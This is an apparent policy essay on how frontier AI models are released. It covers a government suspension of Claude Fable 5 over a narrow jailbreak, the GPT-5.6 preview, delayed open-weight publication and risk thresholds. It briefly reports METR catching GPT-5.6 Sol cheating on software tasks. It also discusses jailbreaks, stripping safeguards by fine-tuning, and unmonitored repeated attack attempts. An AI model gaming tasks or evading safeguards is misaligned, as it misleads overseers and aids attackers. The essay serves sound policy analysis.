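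Anthropic replied that these flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 had all found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the code for the one exploit. The company argued that if the government recalled models over jailbreaks this narrow, no leading developer could release anything new.

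If those tests are right, the jailbreak added almost nothing to what attackers could already do. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but the claim is specific enough for others to check. The best argument for the order is that a small gap in the safeguards may be a sign of larger ones. Anthropic accepted that somebody would probably eventually find a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities, though no tester had yet. But that argument applies to every strong model that relies on safeguards, so it would have justified stopping Fable 5 before its launch as much as three days after.

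The companies and the government also had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since begun drafting a shared scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on how much it lets a user do that existing tools don't, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could discover it. The first criterion is the jailbreak's marginal risk, and Anthropic says Amazon's finding would score very low on that measure.

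The legal basis of the order was doubtful too. Commerce imposed it through a letter telling Anthropic that it now needed a license to export the two models. US law can treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, but Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions whether answering someone's prompt releases any technology. The user never sees the model's weights or code, and Commerce had earlier treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The department could reply that access makes distillation possible, meaning that users could train another model on the answers. The letter also relied on a rule about military intelligence in certain countries, but it barred access for foreigners of every nationality. One company challenged the order in court on June 23.

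Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed selected US organizations to use Mythos 5 again on June 26, citing "significant progress" in talks with Anthropic, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. The government lifted the order on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, after 19 days offline. According to the law firm Steptoe, Anthropic agreed in return to look for security problems itself, coordinate future launches with the government and report malicious use. Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time but interrupts ordinary programming more often.

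The order also hurt the defenders whom the restrictions on Mythos 5 were meant to favor. American organizations lost the model for two weeks, and at the end of June Anthropic was still negotiating access for some American and foreign partners. The order did not cover Mythos Preview, so defenders who had that model could use it instead.

### The GPT-5.6 preview

Two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next release before it launched. This was the first time the government had made such a request of an American AI company, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*. A source told Axios that the administration asked because of the model's "Mythos-like" capability and wanted to be sure companies had adequate safeguards for models this strong. Lutnick wanted every relevant part of the government to have tested and approved the model.

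OpenAI began the preview on June 26. Steptoe reports that the White House approved all of the roughly 20 organizations that took part, that the list was secret, and that nobody could apply to join. OpenAI complied but objected in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that such a process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from users, businesses, "cyber defenders" and others. By July 8, after further testing by CAISI, the company had received what Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* called a green light. It set the public launch for July 9, 13 days after the preview began.

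A wait that short does little harm, but it covered models that may not have needed it. GPT-5.6 came in three versions, called Sol, Terra and Luna from strongest to weakest, and the preview held back all three. Terra performed about as well as GPT-5.5, which people could already use, at half the price. Under a rule that scaled delay with capability, Terra and Luna would probably have come out at once. The argument for holding them back too is that all three versions did much better on one test of building attacks when they had more time to reason, so a weaker version given a lot of time might still have been dangerous.

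OpenAI's own tests suggested that Sol was less dangerous than the government feared. The model found flaws in the Chromium and Firefox browsers and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not produce a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI admitted that such tests can't cover every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools.

The preview also focused on one kind of danger, hacking. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reports that METR caught Sol cheating on software tasks more often than any other public model it had tested in the same setting. Two weeks with trusted partners might show whether the safeguards stop hackers, but would not show much about why a model cheats.

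### The June 2 order and the dispute over licensing

Both interventions followed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which President Trump signed on June 2. The order gave officials 60 days to set up a classified test of models' cyber abilities and a voluntary framework for the companies that build them. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

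A developer could then ask whether its model was covered and give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners got it. The developer and the government would choose those partners together. The public could wait considerably longer than 30 days, since the partners would get access first. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that an earlier draft had allowed up to 90 days and that some people in the industry wanted 14.

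Other parts of the order were meant to make better use of the waiting time. Trump told officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. He also told them to set up a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches.

The administration finished the framework by its deadline at the start of August but refused to publish it. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not reveal what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it. It was still secret on September 10, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In mid-October, Conner (2026) still could not establish in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covers or whether companies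 may share those models with foreign governments.

There is a good reason to keep the tests secret, but not to hide who makes the decision, how long it may take or how a company can appeal.

The order states that it does not authorize any mandatory license or advance approval for new models. A White House official relied on that provision when Axios reported that OpenAI had permission to release, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release. A few days earlier, however, Lutnick had written that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5".

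Critics with very different politics think the voluntary system is really a licensing system. *What Should Be Done* (2026), a post from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, called it a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article for the progressive think tank Center for American Progress, argued that no company could treat a government request as optional after seeing what had happened to Anthropic.

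The critics are largely right about how the system worked in practice in June. The directive to Anthropic was literally a license requirement, although it came from export law and not from the new order. OpenAI faced no such requirement, but it had wanted an open launch and changed its plans two weeks after a competitor lost its best models overnight. Axios' source said OpenAI had been working with the administration since before the directive, so fear may not have been its only reason. Because the framework is secret, it is harder to say whether the system still works this way.

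Conner worries most about what an administration could do with this power if nobody can see how it is used. It could give one political party early access to a model before an election, or hold up a company's model while approving a competitor's. It could also secretly demand changes to a model's answers. These examples are hypothetical, but the administration had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February, which made it harder to trust that the June order was only about security. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser whom Steptoe quotes, could not tell whether the motive was "lawfare against Anthropic" or extreme caution about national security.

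Few of these objections are to the government's power to block releases itself. Conner accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. He wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions, with public disclosure and court review. Anthropic also thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases, under a law with clear and fair procedures.

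### What the head start bought

The best evidence that early access can help comes from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. Mozilla had used Opus 4.6 to find and fix 22 security flaws in Firefox 148. Firefox 150, released in April, fixed 271 flaws found by an early version of Mythos Preview, according to a Mozilla post quoted in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (Schneier, 2026). Most people could not use the model when Mozilla released those fixes.

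An elite human researcher could have found every flaw Mozilla had seen, according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*. The benefit was finding so many so quickly. The twelvefold increase over Opus 4.6 is not a clean comparison of the two models, because Mozilla also relied heavily on custom software that let Mythos Preview run tests and check its own findings. Some of the 271 flaws would not have been enough on their own for an attack, according to *Firefox zero day Mozilla says Claude Mythos found 271 bugs*.

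Elsewhere, repairs have been much slower. Anthropic publishes a ledger of flaws its models have found in open-source software. The security firm VulnCheck has followed it closely, most recently in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). The table compares the count in that review with an earlier one from Garrity (2026), *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. The November figure for reports still waiting comes from Poireault's (2026) digest of the review, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*.

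| Flaws in Anthropic's count | Early September | Early November |
|---|---|---|
| Found by its models | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers, not marked fixed | 2,096 | 4,866 |
| Marked fixed | 202 | 217 |
| Withdrawn | 245 | 419 |
| Duplicates | 2 | 1,654 |

In two months, Anthropic's models found nearly 12,000 more possible flaws, and the number marked as fixed rose by 15. Dividing the 217 fixed flaws by the 37,966 possible ones would be misleading, because maintainers can't fix flaws that nobody has told them about. Of the flaws reported to maintainers that were either fixed or still waiting, about 4 percent were fixed. More than half of the waiting reports had arrived since early September, and even professional vendors typically take over three months to release a patch. But reports from before September had also led to very few fixes in those two months.

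The ledger leaves out many successful fixes. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, checked VulnCheck's figures and pointed out that the ledger covers only what Anthropic reports to open-source projects. If Microsoft or Cisco uses Mythos to repair its own products, those repairs don't appear. Mozilla's 271 fixes alone outnumber all the fixes in the ledger. The ledger can also be out of date, since Anthropic did not update it between May 22 and early September.

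Much of the delay comes from people having to check what the models find. By October 8, Anthropic had more than 29,000 possible flaws and had manually reviewed about 6,000 in six months, according to its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). At that rate, the remaining 23,000 would take almost two years, not counting new ones. Sending them out unchecked would only move the work to maintainers. Curl's maintainers rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's new scanning service, saying they were not real vulnerabilities.

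Even a finished patch does not help everyone. One commenter quoted by InfoQ worried about hundreds of millions of devices with built-in software that their owners can't easily update. Holding a model back for a few more months would do little to protect these devices, because their flaws will still be there when attackers get a similar model.

### How long the lead lasted

The breach through one of Anthropic's vendors showed that attackers were never completely shut out. A single breach is much less serious than a public release, but a small group of skilled attackers may be the only threat that a defender-first program needs to guard against.

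Rivals quickly caught up with Mythos Preview. AISI reportedly rated OpenAI's GPT-5.5, another April model, about level with it on cyber tests. On June 26, 80 days after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI said GPT-5.6 Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on a test of building attacks while using about a third as many output tokens. The Chinese security company 360 said at about the same time that it had an equivalent tool, though a company's announcement is weak evidence.

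These models were imperfect substitutes for an attacker to use. OpenAI's models had safeguards, and a good score on one test does not mean that two models are equally dangerous. Open weights are a more serious problem, and GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview on attacks against browsers after about four months. On June 2, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, but an open-weight developer matched it on this one skill only about two months later.

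Four months was plenty of time for Mozilla, which repaired hundreds of flaws within weeks. As the release-timing models would predict, it was far too short for volunteers who receive more reports than they can read.

### The missing comparison

Nobody knows what would have happened if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April. By November, VulnCheck had linked 442 officially recorded flaws to Anthropic and found evidence that attackers had exploited only two. Defenders may have fixed the others in time, or attackers may have ignored them because they had easier ways in, or used some without anyone noticing. VulnCheck's count doesn't show which of these explanations is right, and it leaves out flaws that only attackers know about.

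Comparing organizations with and without access is only partly informative, because Anthropic did not choose at random which ones got it. It started with some of the world's richest technology companies, which would probably have repaired more flaws than a small charity even without the model. Mosk's finding that firms with access disclosed far more flaws is therefore useful, but it does not show how many attacks access prevented.

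A better test would compare how quickly the first 50 or so organizations and the 150 that Anthropic invited in June repaired similar software before and after each group got access. For future models, a company could select a larger set of suitable defenders and choose at random which ones get access first. A head start of a few weeks would be enough to measure how much faster the first group makes repairs. This comparison would still not show how attackers would have used a public model.

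The 19 days without Fable 5 aren't a good test either, because Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 stayed available and, according to Anthropic, both could do what had alarmed the government. A drop in attacks during those weeks would have been hard to attribute to the order, and the lack of a drop would not have proved that Fable 5 was safe.

### How later models came out

Anthropic has kept the arrangement it introduced in June. Fable 5.2, released in November, is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, but only vetted organizations can use Mythos. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives biological weapons as well as cyberattacks as reasons for the restriction, and life scientists can now apply for access too.

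On October 6, Anthropic made it easier for defenders to join by replacing the invitation-only program with three levels of access, for which security teams can apply. They can also get versions of its ordinary models that block fewer requests. This matters because the ordinary models have caught up. With its safeguards off, Opus 5.5 scored 67.6 percent on one cybersecurity test, compared with 61.7 percent for the restricted Mythos 5.1 and 76.3 percent for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic was therefore selling the public a model that was more skilled at such tasks than one it had restricted, and relying on safeguards to prevent people from using that skill.

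OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra are also public. For cybersecurity, Anthropic's comparison uses the score of a separate model, GPT-6 Cyber, instead of GPT-6 Astra's, which suggests that OpenAI also divides its products by use.

Anthropic, at least, has largely replaced delays before release with lasting differences in access. The public gets each new model without its most dangerous abilities, which only vetted users can use. Anthropic has set no date for giving everyone the Mythos versions, so the restriction could outlast the lead that justified it.

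## Should the weights of older models be published after a lag?

Instead of restricting their strongest models indefinitely, companies could publish the weights once the models are older. In the strictest version, a company offers only hosted access to its newest model and publishes the weights of smaller or earlier ones. In 2025, Özcan and colleagues thought US policy might settle on something similar, encouraging open models up to some level of capability and protecting the most advanced ones as national security assets.

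### What changes when the weights are out

A company can withdraw a hosted model but not published weights. Anyone who has a copy can switch off the filters around the model, train away its refusals or add harmful abilities, and Zhang stresses that they can do all of this in secret.

This matters more than it used to, because much of the protection on recent models lies outside the weights. Fable 5 differs from Mythos 5 mainly in the classifiers around it, so if Anthropic published Fable 5's weights, it would in effect be publishing Mythos 5.

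A license is a weak substitute for these controls. People allegedly used Meta's open models for Chinese military purposes although the license forbade it. Users can also weaken a model's safety training by accident when they fine-tune it, and standard tests often miss the change. Researchers are trying to build protection into the weights, for example by making a model resist tampering or unlearn dangerous knowledge. Özcan and colleagues find these methods promising but still at an early stage.

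The loss of control also makes open weights useful. Researchers who study a model's internal workings need the weights themselves, as do people who can't rely on a distant server. Mozilla gives the example of East African farmers who diagnose diseased cassava leaves with a model that runs on a phone without a signal. A broadcaster in New Zealand builds speech models for Māori, a language with almost no commercial market.

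Demand for open-weight models goes well beyond such cases. In August 2026, eight of the ten most heavily used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, had open weights. OpenRouter's users reach the models over the internet, so many of them probably care more about a low price than about having the weights. Neither the farmers, who need a small model, nor users who need a cheap one require the newest model's weights, which supports the proposal.

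### How xAI, OpenAI and Moonshot published weights

Elon Musk's company xAI has come closest to following the proposal. It published the weights of its first Grok model in March 2024, about four months after previewing it. Grok 2 followed in August 2025, a year after its launch, when xAI was already selling Grok 4. Musk said Grok 3 would follow in about six months, according to The Decoder's *xAI has released Grok 2 as an open model*. That would also have been a year after Grok 3's launch.

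The date came in February 2026, and TechBriefly's *Elon Musk confirms xAI will open source Grok 3 model* (2026) reports that Musk answered "Yes" when asked on X whether Grok 3 would become open. But by late November, the first Grok and Grok 2 still seemed to be the only Grok models with published weights.

Publishing weights late doesn't cause the harm that a lag is meant to prevent, but it stops researchers from planning around the timetable. Safety may not have been the main reason for the timetable. In *Elon Musk’s xAI joins open-source AI race against China*, Jiang described the release of Grok 2 as a move in a commercial race.

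Grok 2 also shows how much value a model can lose before its weights are published. The substitutes that make an old model safe to publish make it less useful. The model's download page, xAI's *Grok 2*, has recorded 7,813 downloads in a month, and none of the hosting companies connected to the site offered the model. Running it takes eight specialized chips. When xAI published the weights, open models were on average only three or four months behind the best closed ones, so people could probably already download something better.

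OpenAI published a smaller model instead of an older one. In August 2025 it released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, in versions with about 120 billion and 20 billion parameters. It had postponed the release, citing safety. *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says that OpenAI asked beforehand whether an attacker could fine-tune the larger version to reach "High" capability, the level at which its safety framework requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

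In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as they could, a method they call malicious fine-tuning. For biology, they trained the model on tasks related to creating a threat and let it browse the web. For hacking, they trained it on capture-the-flag contests, in which players break into practice systems to find hidden text. They then compared its results with those of other open and closed models.

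Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than OpenAI's hosted model o3, which was below the High level in both fields. On most of the biology tests, some other open model already scored about as well as gpt-oss, or nearly as well. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might slightly improve open models' biological abilities but would not substantially advance them.

The test was demanding because OpenAI has better training tools than almost any attacker. But gpt-oss sometimes came close to o3. On one test of practical laboratory knowledge, it scored only 1.2 percentage points lower, according to Zhang. If o3 had been above the High level, OpenAI could hardly have cited gpt-oss's smaller size as evidence that it was safe.

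The Chinese company Moonshot did nearly the opposite of what the proposal recommends. It launched Kimi K3 as a hosted model on July 16, 2026, and SemiAnalysis quotes its promise to publish the weights by July 27. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, noted that Moonshot met that date. The model had 2.8 trillion parameters, making it the largest with open weights. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* placed it just behind GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 on many benchmarks.

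| Model | First available | Weights published | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 1 | November 2023 | March 2024 | 4 months |
| Grok 2 | August 2024 | August 2025 | 12 months |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | Promised for February 2026 | Apparently unpublished after 21 months |
| gpt-oss | August 2025 | August 2025 | None |
| Kimi K3 | July 16, 2026 | July 27, 2026 | 11 days |

Eleven days of hosted use before publication can reveal a common fault, and Moonshot could still have cancelled the publication if it had found one. But eleven days is far too short for anyone to repair software. Kimi K3's size gives some protection against casual users, because the file takes up 1.56 terabytes and few people own the hardware to run it, but it does not stop a government or a rich criminal group.

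Meta has tried a version of the graduated approach with much shorter intervals. In August 2026 it published a small model called Muse Glimmer and promised the weights of the more powerful Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026).

### The dispute over publishing strong models

In 2021, EleutherAI defended its copy of GPT-3 by arguing that such models were useful for research and that withholding them would prevent little harm. It believed that over 99 percent of the damage from GPT-3 was done when OpenAI published the paper describing it, because the paper revealed how simple the method was. EleutherAI reasoned that if volunteers with donated computing power could copy the model, almost anyone could. It also guessed that the most dangerous 1 percent of people would do more than 99 percent of the harm, and expected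 them to get the technology anyway. It therefore considered putting a model behind a paid service "security theatre", and thought people would have to learn to live with a "Photoshop for text" as they had with Photoshop.

Volunteers can no longer copy the best models, but well-funded rivals still can, so the argument partly holds. Its weakness is that the most dangerous people aren't necessarily the best equipped. A small group that wants to make a biological weapon may be extremely dangerous but unable to train a large model. It could fine-tune a published one, though, so the developer's decision whether to publish matters a great deal in this case.

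The Photoshop comparison is also more convincing for fake news than for the fake sexual images that Kapoor and colleagues studied. Defenses against those images remained weak.

Elizabeth Seger and colleagues made the opposing case in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023). They accepted that openness had usually been good for software and AI. But they argued that some models likely to arrive soon could be too dangerous to publish, at least at first, and that developers should look for other ways to provide the benefits of openness. Their argument leaves room for publishing the weights after a lag, if something has changed by then.

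In 2024, the US government took a position between the two. NTIA's *Recommendations* found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights at that time or to rule out restrictions later. The agency wanted the government to collect evidence about specific risks, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and act if a threshold was crossed. It argued that an immediate ban would make that evidence harder to collect.

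Waiting for evidence is risky if the harm can't be undone. NTIA's answer was that the government can test closed models, which usually gain new abilities first, to see what open models will soon be able to do. It called the lag between closed and open models the "policymaking runway". Restrictions work best before the runway ends, because an open model that has the ability may be impossible to remove from circulation.

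The plan depends on a government that can act within the runway, which has recently averaged about four months. NTIA admitted that the US government could not yet monitor many of the risks or respond to them effectively. It also said restrictions would need international agreement to work well, as the Chinese model Kimi K3 illustrates. According to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against one.

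More recent proposals set different levels of access. Özcan and colleagues want openness to increase with demonstrated safety. Most models could stay open. If a frontier model exceeds a safety threshold but has clear scientific value, only credentialed researchers could download it, after applying for access much as they do for medical records in the UK Biobank. Other researchers could experiment with the model in a sandbox, without getting the file. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may never be safe enough to open.

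The sandbox is the safer of these two options because one careless or dishonest researcher could leak a downloaded file to everyone. Under this proposal, a model's age alone doesn't count in favor of releasing it. Nor does it under the 2026 framework that grades open models against the best closed ones, although a model's rank falls as closed models improve.

### Is an older model a known quantity?

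After a year of hosting a model, a company knows much more about it than it did at launch, including what people use it for, which jailbreaks work and which faults turn up only once in millions of conversations. But the company learned all this while filtering and monitoring the model's use, so it knows much less about what an attacker could do with the same weights on their own computer.

Some questions about a model can also stay open no matter how long the company has had it. Zhang reports that in February 2026 Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 might help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic had tested the model extensively and released it anyway, as a hosted model.

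The weights stay the same after publication, but people may learn to do more with them. Fine-tuning is the best-documented way to raise a model's abilities. OpenAI's test of gpt-oss covered what its own staff could achieve with 2025 methods, and someone with better methods or data in 2027 may achieve more. A developer can allow for this by publishing only models that test well below the danger level.

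Better tools also help. Fort's scanner usually found the FreeBSD flaw, while Semgrep's short requests never got a fully correct answer. However, the two tests used different models. Anyone can use a similar scanner with weights that a company published years earlier.

An attacker can also simply try more often. Suppose an old model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a working attack on each attempt, and that the attempts are independent. The chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

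1 − 0.999^*n*

which comes to about 10 percent for 100 attempts, 63 percent for 1,000 and 95 percent for 3,000. A company that hosts the model might notice thousands of similar failures and close the account, but nobody is watching a downloaded copy. Computing also gets cheaper. Mozilla found that the lowest price for answers at the level of GPT-4 fell about 60-fold in 45 months. Much of that drop probably comes from newer models that need less computing, so the cost of running one particular old model will have fallen more slowly.

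Repeated attempts help only if the attacker can tell when one has succeeded. That is easy with an attack on software, which either works or doesn't, but much harder with a biological weapon, where each check may take weeks in a laboratory.

Test results at publication are therefore a minimum estimate of what a model can do. Later gains don't make every old model dangerous, because new methods generally work on newer open models too, and an attacker who has a choice will usually start from the best one. The gains matter most when the old model is still the best one available for some harmful task.

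### Whether defenses keep up

Supporters of delayed publication can reply that defenses improve too. By the time a model is two years old, software companies have fixed many of the flaws it could find, and email filters have adapted to its writing. Defenders can also use the published model to search their own systems for flaws and fix what it finds.

Whether this is enough depends on which side improves faster. Suppose an open copy of a model would do 1 unit of harm this month, and that better defenses cut the monthly harm by a tenth every month. New methods of using the model raise it by a share *g* every month. Each month's harm is then *r* = 0.9 × (1 + *g*) times the previous month's. If a company publishes after *n* months, and *r* is below 1, the total harm from then on is

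*r*^*n* / (1 − *r*)

The table uses invented values for *g* and assumes that nobody publishes a substitute.

| Monthly gain from new methods | Total harm if published now | Total harm if published after a year | Harm avoided by waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 2.8 | 72% |
| 5% | 18.2 | 9.2 | 49% |
| 10% | 100 | 89 | 11% |

The earlier three-model example rested on the same assumption as the top row, that nothing offsets defenders' work. Even modest gains from new methods greatly weaken the case for a fixed wait. If those gains exceed about 11 percent a month, the harm grows every month, and waiting a year avoids only that year's harm.

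Nobody has measured these rates, and they surely differ from one hazard to another. Browsers are probably near the top row, since their makers repair flaws quickly and most copies update automatically. Devices that nobody can update are near the bottom, because their defenses hardly improve. Zhang adds that an attacker needs only one working attack while defenders have to guard every way in, and cites a poll in which experts leaned towards thinking AI favors attackers in the short term.

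The most important defenses may lie outside the model. NTIA suggests restricting the physical materials needed to make a dangerous object, or building better filters against fraudulent email. These measures work against every model, including those that people have already downloaded. But if an old model is safe to publish only because of these measures, the developer has to check that they are in place.

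### What should end the lag

The simplest way to end the lag is to set a release date in advance. Everyone can see when the date arrives, and a company that commits to one can't keep a model closed forever for commercial reasons. But a fixed date doesn't depend on how dangerous the model is. Musk said xAI had trained Grok 3 with ten times as much computing power as Grok 2, yet the planned lag was a year for both.

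A firm release deadline makes more sense for hosted access than for weights, because the company can withdraw a hosted model if the date turns out to be too early. For weights, the company should set a deadline for publicly deciding whether to publish and explaining why, instead of promising to publish. With such a deadline, outsiders would also have learned why Grok 3 was late.

The public availability of a comparable model is a better reason to publish an older model's weights than its age, because the release then adds little to the risk. This stays true as methods improve, because the same fine-tuning, tools and repeated attempts would work about as well on the model that is already public. OpenAI made roughly this comparison with existing open models in biology before it published gpt-oss.

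The comparison has to cover each hazard separately, since Kimi K3's skill at building web pages did not predict how well it could attack Chrome. Testers should compare the models after malicious fine-tuning. The substitute should also run on similar hardware, because a model that fits on a gaming computer adds something new even if Kimi K3 can do the same work on a rack of specialized chips. A company also needs a limit on the total risk, because small increases add up.

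If there is no substitute, the company needs evidence that defenses are ready. For software, that could mean vendors have fixed the flaws the model finds and most users have installed the patches. The standard should be higher than for ending a limited preview, because the company can't recall weights once it publishes them. For biological weapons, the evidence may not exist for many years, and until it does the model should stay hosted, however old it gets. Researchers could still study it in a sandbox.

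By these tests, xAI could probably have published Grok 2's weights well before the model was a year old, while they were more useful. Mythos Preview is a harder case. GLM-5.3 has matched it at attacking browsers, but that is only one skill. Before publishing Mythos Preview's weights, Anthropic would have to show that open models also match it at other kinds of cyberattack and at work on biological weapons, or that defenses against those threats are in place.

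## Which rule should decide how much scrutiny a model gets?

A company can consider each release on its own, but a law or written policy has to state in advance which models require extra testing, safeguards or delay. The rules now in force or in draft are based on a model's size, measured capabilities, novelty, or the company that built it. These criteria mostly give the same result for the best-known models, but they give different results for small models with one dangerous skill and huge models with none.

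### Two models to try out the rules

This section uses two invented models as examples, the student and the giant. A startup trained the student, which has 8 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens of text written by a frontier model. The student is ordinary at most tasks but nearly as good as the frontier model at turning software flaws into working attacks. The startup wants to publish the student's weights.

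The giant comes from a large company, which will offer it only through hosted access. It has a trillion active parameters and trained on 50 trillion tokens, but it is no better at anything than models the public has used for a year. By the usual rule of thumb, their training took

student: 6 × (8 × 10^9) × 10^12 ≈ 5 × 10^22 FLOP

giant: 6 × 10^12 × (5 × 10^13) = 3 × 10^26 FLOP

The giant used about 6,000 times as much compute as the student, but the student is the one an attacker would want.

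### Size: the EU AI Act and California's SB 53

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The model's developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it finds, protect the weights and report serious incidents. The developer may argue that its model is an exception.

The student falls far below the threshold. Under the Act's preamble, the computing used to generate training text also counts, but this makes little difference. If the teacher has 200 billion active parameters, writing a trillion tokens takes about 4 × 10^23 operations, and the student's total is still less than a twentieth of the threshold. The Commission can designate a smaller model as a systemic risk, but somebody would have to notice the student's skill first, and its weights might already be public by then.

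California's SB 53 sets its compute threshold at 10^26 operations, ten times higher than the EU's. Any developer above that threshold must publish a report when it releases a new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. If it also earns more than $500 million a year, it must publish and follow a framework that explains how it judges whether a model could cause a catastrophe. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would face extra duties in the EU but none under SB 53.

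Neither law requires a company to get permission before releasing a model. Both use compute as a first filter, much as Heim and Koessler recommended, which catches very large models but misses smaller ones trained on a larger model's outputs.

### Capability: the companies' own thresholds

Most companies' safety frameworks base their safeguards on what a model can do in tests. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the twelve frameworks companies had published by December 2025. Nine set capability thresholds, and eight stated conditions for halting a model's development.

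OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself, with two thresholds for each. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says a model at the "High" level could make an existing route to severe harm easier, while one at the "Critical" level could open up a new route. A High model needs strong safeguards before release, and a Critical model needs them during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it.

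Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Each is the minimum set of abilities a model would need to cause severe harm if nobody took precautions. They cover misuse, machine-learning research and models that act against their developers' intentions.

Anthropic's thresholds cover similar dangers. In its current policy, from July 2026, Anthropic recommends that a developer whose model crosses a threshold make a strong argument that the model is safe enough, but it does not fix the tests in advance. It considers the threshold for automated AI research crossed if its models could replace its whole research staff at no more than about five times the cost. Doubling the pace of AI progress would also count.

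Capability thresholds rank the student and the giant correctly, provided that someone tests them. The student would probably need strong safeguards, and under a framework like OpenAI's, its maker would have to show that the risk was low before publishing the weights. But these frameworks bind only the companies that adopt them, and a startup may not have one. None of the twelve companies in METR's comparison was Chinese, although Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open-weight models.

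A capability threshold can also apply before release. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in its unreleased model Astra. It had concluded this the night before, after several days of tests. A rule based on training compute could have flagged Astra earlier but could not have identified hacking as the problem.

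The hard part of using a fixed threshold is deciding whether a model has crossed it. Anthropic (2026) concluded in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached one of its thresholds for automated research, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming difficult and more subjective than it would like. It had already promised a report on the risk of sabotage for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. That comparison with an earlier model gave Anthropic a clearer reason to investigate than the fixed threshold did.

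Companies can also change their frameworks. GovAI worried that competitors would use Anthropic's 2026 rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, but it preferred honesty about limits to promises a company would not keep.

### Novelty: how far a model goes beyond earlier ones

The EU's Code of Practice, which companies can follow to show they comply with the AI Act, reduces some duties for models that resemble ones already assessed. For each systemic risk, a company can compare its new model with an earlier one whose risk it has found acceptable. The new model counts as similarly safe or safer if it scores no higher on relevant tests and no known difference in its design, abilities or safeguards would raise the risk. The company can then skip the independent outside evaluation that the Code would otherwise call for.

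The same legal system that singles out the very large model for its size might also reduce its burden after a comparison with an earlier model. But the developer has to know the earlier model in detail, which usually means having built it, so a resemblance to a rival's secret model would not be enough.

The student model is too small for the Code's systemic-risk duties to apply. If they did apply, its developer could not claim relief because the student resembles its teacher, since publishing the weights would let anyone remove the teacher's safeguards.

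The Partnership on AI, a group of companies, researchers and civil society organizations, defines its top tier by novelty. *PAI’s Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* reserves this tier for general-purpose models that go well beyond the state of the art. One possible sign of such a model is that it uses far more computing power than is currently standard, so the giant might land in the top tier despite being unremarkable. The student would be in the middle tier, which includes narrow models that could help with cyberattacks.

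Written criteria can go out of date as easily as numerical ones. For example, the guidance lists the ability to carry out commands or act directly in the real world as another sign of a top-tier model. That ability was unusual when the guidance was written, apparently while Google's chatbot was still called "Bard", but many ordinary AI agents now have it.

Early company rules measured novelty by growth in compute. Anthropic's 2023 policy called for new tests whenever effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) increased fourfold. OpenAI's first framework used a doubling and Google DeepMind's used a sixfold increase, so there was little agreement about how much growth makes a model new.

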